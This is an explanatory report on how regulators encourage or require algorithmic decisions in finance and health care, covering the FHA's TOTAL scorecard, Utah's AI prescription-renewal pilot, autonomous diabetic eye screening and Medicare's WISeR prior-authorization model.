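# Regulators' encouragement of algorithmic decisions in finance and health, and the case for and against mandating them

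## What it means for a regulator to favour an algorithm

Rules on automated lending can guarantee a role for a person or for an algorithm. In the European Union, a lender that uses software to judge whether a consumer can afford a loan must have a person review the case if the consumer asks. In the United States, a lender that wants the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), the government's mortgage insurer, to cover a home loan must in nearly every case put the application through a government algorithm.

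The European rule is Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, as the Library of Congress explains in *European Union* (2023), and leaves mortgages to other law. Article 18 does not itself forbid automated creditworthiness checks, but when a check involves automated processing of personal data, it lets the borrower demand an explanation of the assessment and its logic, give their own view, and request a review of the decision.

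The American algorithm is called TOTAL, for Technology Open To Approved Lenders. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the FHA's parent department, built this statistical scorecard, which uses a borrower's credit history and application data. According to HUD's *TOTAL Scorecard*, lenders must score every "forward" mortgage (an ordinary home loan, not a reverse mortgage) except streamline refinances, which are simplified replacements of loans the FHA already insures, and assumptions, where a buyer takes over the seller's loan. The scorecard returns either "Accept", which means the FHA will insure the loan without a manual underwriting review except in some listed cases, or "Refer", which means a human underwriter must review the file.

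Regulators of finance and health care now have many rules that restrict algorithmic decisions and many that favour them, though the second kind is less familiar. An algorithmic decision here means a decision about a person or firm that a formula, a statistical model or an AI system makes or largely determines. This definition is deliberately wide. In *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a body of four UK regulators, also included simple statistical models as well as AI, and cited the conventional statistical method that England's exam regulator used to decide school-leavers' grades in 2020.

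In lending, the simplest algorithm is a formula that awards points for things like a steady job and an unblemished repayment record, and grants a loan to anyone who scores above, say, 60. A statistical model does much the same with weights estimated from thousands of past loans. A language model acting as an agent, which can use other software and take actions, might read the payslips, query a credit bureau and write the letter to the applicant. Unlike a fixed formula, a language model may give different answers to the same inputs. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), observes that this is hard to justify where a firm may need to show why it treated one customer differently from another.

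### Degrees of automation

The simplest division is between decisions made by a system alone and decisions made by a person with a system's help. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) illustrates the first with a spam filter and the second with a bank employee who decides on a loan after seeing an AI system's credit assessment. The second category is broad, covering both an underwriter who uses a computer for one calculation and one who clicks "yes" on finished files all day.

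Engineers have long used finer scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation, drawn up for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Mills uses the five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). Each level is named after the role left to the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Feng and colleagues explain the levels by keeping the AI system, its tools and the user's request fixed and changing only the human's role.

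The same exercise works for a loan application. Suppose a woman asks a bank to lend her £8,000 over four years to replace her car. The bank has an underwriter and one AI system, which can read documents, query a credit bureau, send letters and release money.

When the underwriter is the **operator**, she runs the case and calls on the system when she wants help. For example, she asks it to total the applicant's rent and card payments over six months, uses the result to decide what to check next, and makes the decision herself.

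As a **collaborator**, she shares the work with the system. It drafts a plan for the assessment, which she edits, and it checks the income figures while she phones the employer about a gap in the work history. She can take over any part of the system's work at any time.

When she is a **consultant**, the system now runs the assessment from start to finish and refers questions to her, such as whether to treat the applicant's overtime as regular income. She can comment and ask for a step to be run again, but in Feng and colleagues' version she may have no way to take over. The system then recommends a loan at a certain rate. Mills places AI recommendations on small-business and specialist lending at this level, with underwriters guiding the unusual cases.

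As an **approver** she sees a finished file: the decision, the rate, the letter ready to go. She authorises it or sends it back.

As an **observer**, she watches approval rates, arrears and complaints but does not see the file. The system grants the loan and pays out the money within limits the bank set beforehand. Feng and colleagues give the observer only an emergency off-switch. Mills gives her a slightly larger role, stepping in when the system goes outside its limits.

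The most important dividing line for a regulator is somewhere near the fourth level. An autonomous decision is an algorithmic decision that takes effect without a person approving that case. Every decision at the observer level is autonomous, but some at the approver level can be too, because in both accounts approvers sign off only the steps that someone has marked as important. If the bank requires a signature only on loans above £10,000, the woman with the car gets an autonomous decision, even though the bank can truthfully say that its system has a human approver.

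The third level is ambiguous because Mills describes it in two ways. In his executive summary, the AI recommends and the human decides; in his chart of the spectrum, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. A person has decided the application under the first description, but perhaps not under the second. An older scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers, has a level at which the *AI* is the consultant and acts only when a human calls on it. That level is close to Mills's level with the human as operator. A firm that tells its regulator it uses AI "at consultant level" therefore leaves unclear how much the human decides.

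The scale measures autonomy, not how advanced the technology is. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable system can be set to ask before every step, and a crude one can run unattended on a narrow task. Similarly, Mills argues that if a bank already assesses loan applications automatically, adding AI to that process does not change the human role. The points formula that approves small loans overnight is therefore already at the observer end of the scale, even without a language model. Mills expects firms to automate routine and reversible tasks from end to end but keep human approval or review for riskier ones.

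The scale leaves out the woman who wants the car, because its five roles belong to whoever uses the system and she is not using it. She would have a role only if she had her own AI agent comparing lenders for her. (In a survey of 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review, 36% said they would definitely or probably use an AI that made recommendations about their finances, 30% one that acted but asked permission each time, and 20% one that acted alone on goals set in advance.) Article 18 instead gives her a right against the bank's system. She can also use that right after the decision, so the person who reviews her case need not be a "human in the loop" in the usual sense, someone who must review or approve an algorithm's output before it takes effect.

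### Five instruments

A regulator can encourage firms to use algorithms in five ways, listed here from weakest to strongest. The first is permission, which means lifting a ban, granting a waiver or confirming that a practice is lawful. The second is payment, as when a public health insurer pays a clinic for using the software or pays a contractor to run it. Payment is used mainly by health authorities, since financial regulators seldom buy anything from the firms they oversee. The third is favourable treatment, which costs the regulator no money. A firm that uses an approved algorithm gets lighter paperwork, a lower capital requirement or some protection from blame, while a firm that relies on its staff does not. The fourth is a supervisory expectation, which is something the regulator tells firms they should do. It is not binding, but the regulator can examine a firm the next year and ask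 why it has not done it. The fifth is a requirement, and a firm that breaks it risks a penalty or the loss of access to a programme.

The first four count as encouragement, meaning any act that makes using an algorithm easier, better paid or safer for a firm than not using it, without requiring it. Permission is a doubtful case because, by itself, it only lets a firm choose between an algorithm and a human on equal terms. It becomes encouragement when the permitted route is also the shorter one. The order is not exact in practice, since a large enough payment may move a hospital faster than a polite letter from a supervisor moves a bank.

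HUD has favoured its TOTAL algorithm in several of these ways. *FHA TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard* (2004) left use optional but set procedures for lenders and software vendors "if they opt to use" it. A later FHA handbook made scoring compulsory for most loans, which HUD justified by the agency's "positive experience" with the tool. Lenders also receive favourable treatment under the requirement, since an "Accept" spares them a manual review. Whether other regulators will also turn permission into a requirement is an open question, but one cannot assume that use will remain optional.

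### Consulting and following

A rule that a lender must use an algorithm can be a mandate to consult it or a mandate to follow it. A mandate to consult requires the firm to obtain the algorithm's output but leaves a person free to depart from it. Under a mandate to follow, the output decides the case, apart from listed exceptions. A rule that a formula must rank the patients waiting for a transplant is a mandate to follow if the next organ goes to the patient ranked first.

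HUD requires lenders to consult the TOTAL scorecard but forbids them to accept or deny a mortgage solely on its assessment, and they must still underwrite every loan by the FHA's handbook. After a "Refer", however, the lender must send the file to a human underwriter, whatever its own staff think of the borrower. The loan can still be approved or denied, but the requirement for manual underwriting affects the result, if only because it takes time and money.

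Rules can also require people to depart from an algorithm in cases specified in advance. A 2013 letter from HUD to lenders covered a class of refinancing for people who owed more than their homes were worth. If such a borrower had a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income, the lender had to downgrade an "Accept" from HUD's own scorecard to a "Refer" and have a person underwrite the loan.

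### Wrong refusals, wrong approvals and overrides

Suppose 100 people apply for loans, of whom 90 would repay and 10 would default. An algorithm that looks for likely defaulters flags 15 people, and the bank refuses them. Seven of the 15 would have defaulted. The other eight would have repaid, so they are false positives. The three defaulters the algorithm missed are false negatives, and they get their loans. That makes 11 mistakes. A stricter setting might flag 25 people and catch nine of the ten defaulters, but the bank would then refuse 16 people who would have repaid, so reducing one kind of mistake increases the other.

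An override is a person's decision to depart from what the algorithm recommends. Suppose the underwriter reviews the original 15 refusals and reverses five. The mistakes fall from 11 to eight if four of those five are good borrowers, but rise to 12 if only two are. A right to override is worth having only if the person who holds it can tell which cases to reverse. The bank will struggle to find out whether the underwriter can, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

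The two kinds of error also harm different people. The bank bears most of the loss from a false negative, while the refused applicant bears most of the harm from a false positive. Harm is divided similarly in health care under prior authorization, where an insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay for it. A patient has to wait if an algorithm wrongly flags a request as unnecessary, whereas the insurer pays for unnecessary treatment if the algorithm wrongly passes a request.

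Regulators who favour algorithms tend to cite lower cost, wider access for people whom firms found too expensive to serve, speed, consistency and better fraud detection. HUD, for example, advertises that TOTAL responds in real time, around the clock, and puts every applicant through the same scoring process whichever vendor's software the lender uses. But the DRCF warned that a human in the loop is "not a foolproof safeguard" and that poor visibility into these systems can undermine accountability, and Mills fears that firms relying on similar models could all go wrong together.

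## Permission to decide without a clinician

In Utah, as elsewhere in the United States, only a licensed professional may authorise a pharmacist to dispense a prescription drug. A company whose software did this alone would be practising without a licence. A regulator that wants to allow this can ask the legislature to change the law, or it can agree not to enforce it.

Utah took the second course with Doctronic, a company that runs an AI health assistant. They signed an agreement in October 2025, and the state announced it in January 2026. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the programme as the first state-approved one in the country to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions about prescription renewals. Officials hoped it would reduce the delays that lead people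 with chronic conditions to miss their medication.

### A promise not to enforce

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it negotiate "regulatory mitigation agreements", which are temporary exceptions to state rules for one company and one product. The agency that regulates the industry must also sign each agreement. For Doctronic that was the Division of Professional Licensing, which, like the AI office, is part of the Department of Commerce. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, said of the legal lines between medical professions that the department "draws and redraws those lines all the time" (Fierce Healthcare, *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*).

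In the signed text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the Division promises to take no action against Doctronic for unlawful conduct when its software renews prescriptions in the agreed way. It makes a similar promise to the physicians named on those prescriptions, so long as they act only as the named prescriber and do not deal with the patient. Without this promise, they could face discipline for renewals that no human had reviewed. Under the agreement, the AI's interview also counts as the patient history that a telehealth provider must take.

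The promise binds only the Division. Patients can still sue, though who would be liable for a wrong renewal is a separate question. Privacy law still applies, and either the office or the company can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug, but it may not start a new drug or change a dose. The original list had 192 entries, including statins, contraceptives, antidepressants and the blood thinner apixaban, as well as vitamin E and melatonin. It excluded controlled substances, and the company left out injectable drugs. The state later removed butalbital, a sedative found in some headache tablets, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, leaving about 190.

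Suppose a man in rural Utah has no refills left for lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on the list. He opens a free account, proves his identity through an outside verification service and photographs the label on his pill bottle. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name is his. It then checks Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, for a more recent prescription. If his doctor changed the dose last month, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

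If the records match, the software interviews him. It asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, and whether he has noticed side effects. It also asks about his other medicines and supplements, his allergies, any recent changes in his health, and whether he has had the laboratory tests the drug requires. If his answers fit the clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to his pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI system. The software must escalate the case to a physician if it is too complex, the information conflicts, or his condition suggests a complication. He or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point.

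Much of this depends on what the patient says. Lisinopril can affect the kidneys and raise potassium, so doctors monitor both with blood tests. His usual clinic could look up the results, whereas the software has his prescription history and his own account. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records for the pilot. It weighed the advantages against the information that clinicians across the country ordinarily have when they renew a prescription. The State of Utah's later slides for its medical board listed better requirements on health records among the changes to the pilot.

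### Withdrawing the physician

The agreement reduces physician review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients, as first agreed | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the event |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

Renewals become autonomous decisions in phase 2, because the man may have his tablets before any physician looks at his case. A reviewer who finds a mistake can still contact him, but can no longer stop the prescription. In phase 3, no physician would look at most cases. A physician's name still appears on every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains this in its *Frequently Asked Questions* by saying that a physician approves each refill, either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the system.

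The office has since made it harder to leave phase 1. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications needs 250, and the office must still approve the move. The drug list has nine classes, so if the groups match those classes, the company needs 2,250 supervised prescriptions before the whole list can move to phase 2. Under the old rule, antidepressants could have moved to phase 2 after 250 prescriptions that were mostly for blood-pressure tablets.

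Even 250 reviews are too few to find rare but serious mistakes. Suppose one renewal in 500 contained an error that could put someone in hospital. Reviewers checking 250 renewals would have about a 61% chance of seeing no such error. After 1,250 reviews, the original total for the first two phases, that chance falls to about 8%. But 1,000 patients would have received their prescriptions before a reviewer checked them.

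The pass mark is also unclear. The office says a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric rate of agreement with clinicians before it moves to lighter monitoring. Doctronic's agreement lists physician agreement as a benchmark for phase 1 but gives no number.

### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published data from the first five months, all from phase 1. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% for reasons such as needing new laboratory work (ACDIS, *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*).

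Reports put the physicians' agreement with the AI at either 91% or 97%. Both figures come from the state's datasheet but measure different things, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first physician to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time. When that physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

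Out of 100 requests, the AI recommends renewing roughly 72 and escalates the other 28. The first physician agrees with roughly 66 of the 72 recommendations and questions six, and the second physician agrees with the AI on four of those six. If the published rate for clinical escalations applies to all 28 escalated cases, physicians consider about 19 of the escalations appropriate and nine overly cautious. The first physician would then agree with the AI in about 85 of the 100 cases.

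The better measure of agreement is therefore 91%. A second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the rate but never lower it. Had second physicians also checked the 66 renewals that the first had approved, they might have queried some of those. The second reviews still suggest that some of the disagreement reflected differences between doctors rather than a failing of the software. The state told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

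Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, working from the information that the AI had gathered. If the software failed to ask a patient about a dizzy spell, the reviewer could not have known about it, and the case would probably count as agreement. Fierce Healthcare also cautions that the small sample limits the findings.

In its slides, the state called the system's excess caution in escalating renewals "good", but Adam Oskowitz, a physician and co-chief executive of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications. Tuning would spare some patients an unnecessary wait but, as with a lender's cut-off, would probably also let through more renewals that a physician should have stopped.

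Early evidence on safety was reassuring but limited. After about three months, the office said in a status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. The state's reason for the pilot was to reduce missed doses, but the published figures show how often doctors agreed with the software, not whether patients missed fewer doses.

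Seven months after its launch, the pilot was still in phase 1, and the state had begun an independent review of the data. The agreement's initial 12 months ran to late October 2026, and the office said any continuation would require a new decision.

### The physicians' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also disputed that renewals are routine: "Each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making". It argued that a physician has to look for side effects and new drug interactions and check that the dose is still right, and that patients who go without these checks may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

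The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials wrote that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that the AI's questions covered the checks the board had listed. Since a physician still approved every renewal, they saw no reason to suspend the pilot. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and said that such letters should come out of public meetings.

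Physician approval addresses the board's worry about phase 1 but not about the later phases, when that approval is no longer required. The board and Doctronic disagree more fundamentally about what to compare the software with. The board described what a physician ought to do at each renewal, while Doctronic, in its proposal to the state, described what it says happens in practice: "Clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient". If Doctronic is right, a structured interview could be an improvement even if it falls short of a proper consultation. The pilot cannot settle this, because its benchmarks compare the AI with physicians who know they are taking part in a review, not with physicians in a busy clinic approving refills between appointments.

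Other doctors' groups were also worried. KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah* quotes John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, warning that "without physician input" AI "poses serious risks". In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. The board and the AI office have since set up a joint working group, which now sees proposals for new pilots.

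Two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, have refill agreements, but the proposals have also gone beyond refills. In October 2026 the state approved Nolla Health's software to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Another company, Expect Fitness, is allowed to assess patients and give them pelvic-floor exercises. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the October pilots could eventually run without human review. The office says that starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than continuing one, and it limits Nolla to mild acne and creams from an approved list. Outside evaluators will now also vet new proposals. Even so, the state approved software to diagnose patients before its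 first pilot, which renews existing prescriptions, had left phase 1.

### What the device regulators have said

Utah could waive only its own rules. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) notes that federal law does not technically let AI programs handle prescriptions either. However, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices as well as drugs, had signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The Utah office says its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority over medical software. If the FDA still does not intervene, patients will depend mainly on the safeguards in the state's agreements.

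In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from device regulation, provided the health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026 and gave more leeway to software that offers a clinician a single recommendation, but the condition remains. Software that acts before any clinician has looked at the case would have difficulty meeting it.

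The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care. The commission collected evidence until February 2026.

### Eye screening: from permission to payment

The FDA has authorized autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment can prevent much of the resulting blindness. People with diabetes therefore need regular eye exams, but many never make the separate trip to a specialist.

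In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, the first device to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. A member of staff in a primary care office photographs the patient's eyes. The software then reports either that it has found more than mild retinopathy and the patient should see an eye specialist, or that it has not and the patient should be screened again in a year.

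Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The staff who photographed their eyes had no experience of retinal imaging. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, and the researchers compared these grades with the software's results.

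Of the 819 people with usable results from both, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software caught 173 of them and missed 25, and it wrongly referred 65 of the other 621. After adjusting for how they recruited patients, the researchers reported a sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the test catches) of 87.2% and a specificity (the share of those without it whom the test clears) of 90.7%. Both exceeded the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

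This is firmer evidence than Utah has so far. The trial tested the software against a standard independent of its output, while Utah's reviewers relied on the software's interview. The task is also narrower. A patient referred by mistake makes an unnecessary visit to a specialist. A missed case is worse, but the patient is due another test in a year.

The FDA's decision made the test legal to sell, but clinics also needed a way to charge for it. From 2021 American doctors had a billing code, 92229, for retinal imaging that software analyses by itself at the point of care. Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled people, set a national price for it the following year. Health plans have their own reason to want the software in their clinics, although no regulator has required them to use it. The National Committee for Quality Assurance, which rates American health plans, counts a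 retinal image read by AI towards its measure of how many members with diabetes have had an eye examination, so using the software can improve a plan's poor score.

A later trial showed why clinics might want it too. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to an AI examination during a clinic visit or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Much of the gain probably came from convenience, since a human reading the same photographs on the spot might have achieved something similar, if one had been available.

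Routine use has nonetheless come slowly. Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, found only about 15,000 claims under the eye-screening code in a large national database by mid-2023, although about 38 million people in the United States have diabetes. Adoption has gone further in Scotland, where the public screening programme has used software for more than a decade to pick out images with no sign of disease, so that human graders can concentrate on the rest. A single public body runs the Scottish screening and could build the software into the service, whereas each US clinic had to decide whether the fee would cover the cost of a camera.

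## Paying for automated review in Medicare

Medicare pays clinics the same fee for an AI eye test whatever the test finds. Since January 2026, it has also been paying technology companies to review doctors' treatment requests in six states, but those companies earn money only when they refuse a request.

The programme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is a test that will run until the end of 2031. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, picked one company each for Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and invited the companies to use AI. WISeR applies to traditional Medicare, the government's own insurance, which has rarely required prior authorization, whereas Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, routinely requires it. The model covers about a dozen kinds of non-emergency treatment,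 including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, which cover wounds that will not heal.

### One request

A doctor in Texas might want to implant a nerve stimulator in a woman with chronic pain. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the doctor has to send a form with the patient's details and the procedure and diagnosis codes, along with supporting records such as visit notes, scans and details of the treatments she has already tried. The doctor can send the request to the company (the "vendor") through its website, or more slowly through the Medicare administrative contractor, a private insurer that processes Medicare's claims in the region.

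The vendor checks the file against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Outsiders know little about how the software does this, but CMS wants it to approve requests automatically "wherever possible", so the software can approve a request on its own. Before the vendor refuses a request, a licensed clinician must review the case and confirm that it does not meet the rules. Some state laws also require this of private insurers. The vendor normally has three days to answer, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient's life or health.

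If the vendor approves, the contractor will generally pay the claim. If it refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the vendor. But an appeal is possible only after the doctor has performed the procedure and Medicare has denied the claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper in *CMS launches WISeR Model* (2026). To appeal, the woman would have to go ahead with a procedure that costs about $17,000 after a written warning that Medicare was not expected to pay.

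The doctor can also skip prior authorization, implant the device and send in the bill. The contractor then passes the claim to the same vendor, which asks for the records and has a clinician review them before Medicare pays. Skipping authorization avoids the wait, but the doctor may not be paid. Contractors used to review only a small percentage of claims this way.

On either route, the contractor must follow the vendor's decision to pay or deny the claim, although the vendor's clinicians can overrule their own software. CMS planned an exemption, starting in July, for doctors who win approval at least 90% of the time, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*.

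### What a refusal earns

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the vendor's payment in words. As a formula, it is roughly:

payment = S × (1 − d) × r × q

S is the averted spending, d the discount, r the payment rate and q the quality adjustment. When the vendor refuses a prior authorization request, S is a regional benchmark, the average Medicare spends in that region when a patient has the procedure. When the vendor refuses a claim after treatment, S is what Medicare would have paid for it. The document gives no numbers for d or r. Writing the discount as (1 − d) assumes that Medicare sets aside part of the saving before the vendor takes its share.

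A reasonable stand-in for the nerve stimulator's benchmark is $17,200, the national average for stimulator services in 2024 according to the health-policy research group KFF. The 10% discount below is purely an assumption. The 20% payment rate is also assumed, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says that vendors can receive up to 20% of the savings. EFF, which obtained a CMS guide to the quality scores, also reports that low scores reduce payments by only 5–10%.

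| One refused stimulator | Good quality score | Worst quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Averted spending | $17,200 | $17,200 |
| After the discount (assumed 10%) | $15,480 | $15,480 |
| Vendor's share (assumed 20%) | $3,096 | $3,096 |
| After the quality adjustment | $3,096 | $2,786 |

The vendor earns nothing for approving the same request. The quality adjustment makes a refusal slightly less profitable, but the vendor still has an incentive to refuse.

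The score applies to all of a vendor's payments, so it gives the vendor some reason to be careful. Suppose a vendor with a good score makes 1,000 refusals like this one and earns about $3.1 million. If it then refuses so many valid requests that its score falls to the bottom, it needs about 1,111 refusals to earn the same amount. A vendor that could raise its refusals by more than 11% would earn more, leaving aside its costs and any other penalties. With a 5% reduction in payments, it would break even by raising refusals about 5%.

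Other parts of the design matter more. CMS pays nothing for a refusal that the doctor overturns by resubmitting or appealing, and it pays only once per patient for each service. The vendor also pays for every resubmission. So a wrongful refusal is profitable mainly when the doctor or patient gives up, and for a cheap treatment it may not be profitable at all. If the averted spending were $600, the vendor would receive $108 under the same assumptions, which might not cover the clinician's time.

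CMS can also withhold payment from a vendor that performs poorly or expel it from the programme. Expulsion would cost a vendor far more than a low score, but the threat works only if CMS's audits catch wrongful refusals. CMS argues that vendors will want to get each decision right the first time, which is plausible for refusals that doctors are likely to contest but less so for the rest. DLA Piper points out that when CMS previously paid auditors contingency fees, this led to denials and a large backlog of appeals. The administrative contractors have no such incentive to deny, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

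### Approvals and delays

In Texas, the vendor Cohere Health approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after physician review, PYMNTS reported in June, citing Washington Post Intelligence. Of every 100 requests, about 38 did not pass at first, and 22 of those passed later. PYMNTS attributed the increase to Cohere's physicians but did not make clear whether they reviewed requests before or after the patient's doctor received a refusal. If it was before, Cohere's physicians were approving more than half of the cases that had not passed at first. If it was after, many patients waited longer for treatment that Medicare covers, perhaps because their doctors had left something out of the file.

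Private Medicare Advantage plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. The comparison is loose, since those plans review a wide range of care while WISeR covers treatments that CMS already suspects are overused. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS Innovation Center, said the agency expected "some variation" from the private plans early on.

Results in other states were quite different. The CMS records that EFF obtained show that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more than it approved. In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that the company would approve every request until the software was ready. Early approval rates therefore reflect differences among vendors as much as differences among patients.

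Many vendors also missed their deadlines, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Genzeon said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog, and Zyter blamed technical problems that it said had not affected its clinical reviews.

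In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. One patient, whom Senator Patty Murray named as Joanne, waited six weeks for an injection to relieve pain from a herniated disc. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". Much of the trouble came from ordinary administrative failures, such as broken websites, rather than the AI's judgement. Hanson also notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. But the problems continued after the launch, and by early September CMS had required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan for missing the 72-hour limit, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

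### Fewer procedures

WISeR seems to have reduced treatment. Neprash and Barnett (*JAMA*, October 2026) compared health records from the six states with records from the rest of the country over the programme's first six months. Steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%, according to a summary of the study in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests that the reviews caused the drop. The records included patients with other insurance, so the fall among Medicare patients may have been larger.

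But the effect faded between the first quarter and the second, and the researchers could not tell whether the procedures that were not performed would have been wasteful. Accurate refusals would cause such a drop, but so would long delays or doctors who stopped requesting approval.

The sums involved are modest by Medicare's standards. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) puts spending on the targeted services at $12.3 billion nationwide in 2024, or 5.3% of what traditional Medicare spent on Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care. Skin substitutes made up 83% of that, and the other services came to $2.0 billion. About 207,500 people in the six states used at least one of the services, roughly a fifth of the national total. If those states also account for about a fifth of the spending, about $400 million a year is under review there,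 excluding skin substitutes.

### Was prior authorization the right tool?

CMS says it chose services that have a record of fraud or overuse and can harm patients who do not need them. It has not changed what Medicare covers, and a doctor who gets approval knows in advance that Medicare will pay.

Skin substitutes are the programme's best example of waste. KFF found that spending on them rose from $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, mainly because the average price per service rose by 820%, while use rose by 84%. Mike Crapo, a Republican senator from Idaho, argued that "technology-based scrutiny" could have caught such a surge. It might have, but prior authorization can only stop a treatment, not lower its price. CMS dealt with the price separately in January 2026 by setting a fixed national rate, which it expects to cut spending on skin substitutes by nearly 90%. Spending on the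 other targeted services rose by only 6.6% over the five years, less than Part B spending as a whole. Rapid growth therefore doesn't justify reviewing those services, though some of the procedures may still be wasteful.

Critics fear that WISeR will bring the practices of private plans into traditional Medicare. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, argued this in a debate on 16 July (Congressional Record, 2026). He said that Medicare Advantage insurers denied more than 4 million requests in 2024, and that patients or doctors appealed only one denial in ten but won eight in ten of those appeals. He concluded that the plans use prior authorization to block legitimate care.

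The appeals show that the plans refuse a good deal of care they should cover, though not that 80% of all denials are wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. For WISeR, the low rate of appeals is the more worrying figure, because if a tenth of refusals went to appeal and 80% of those appeals succeeded, a vendor would lose its payment on only 8% of its refusals, not counting successful resubmissions.

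### Congress and the courts

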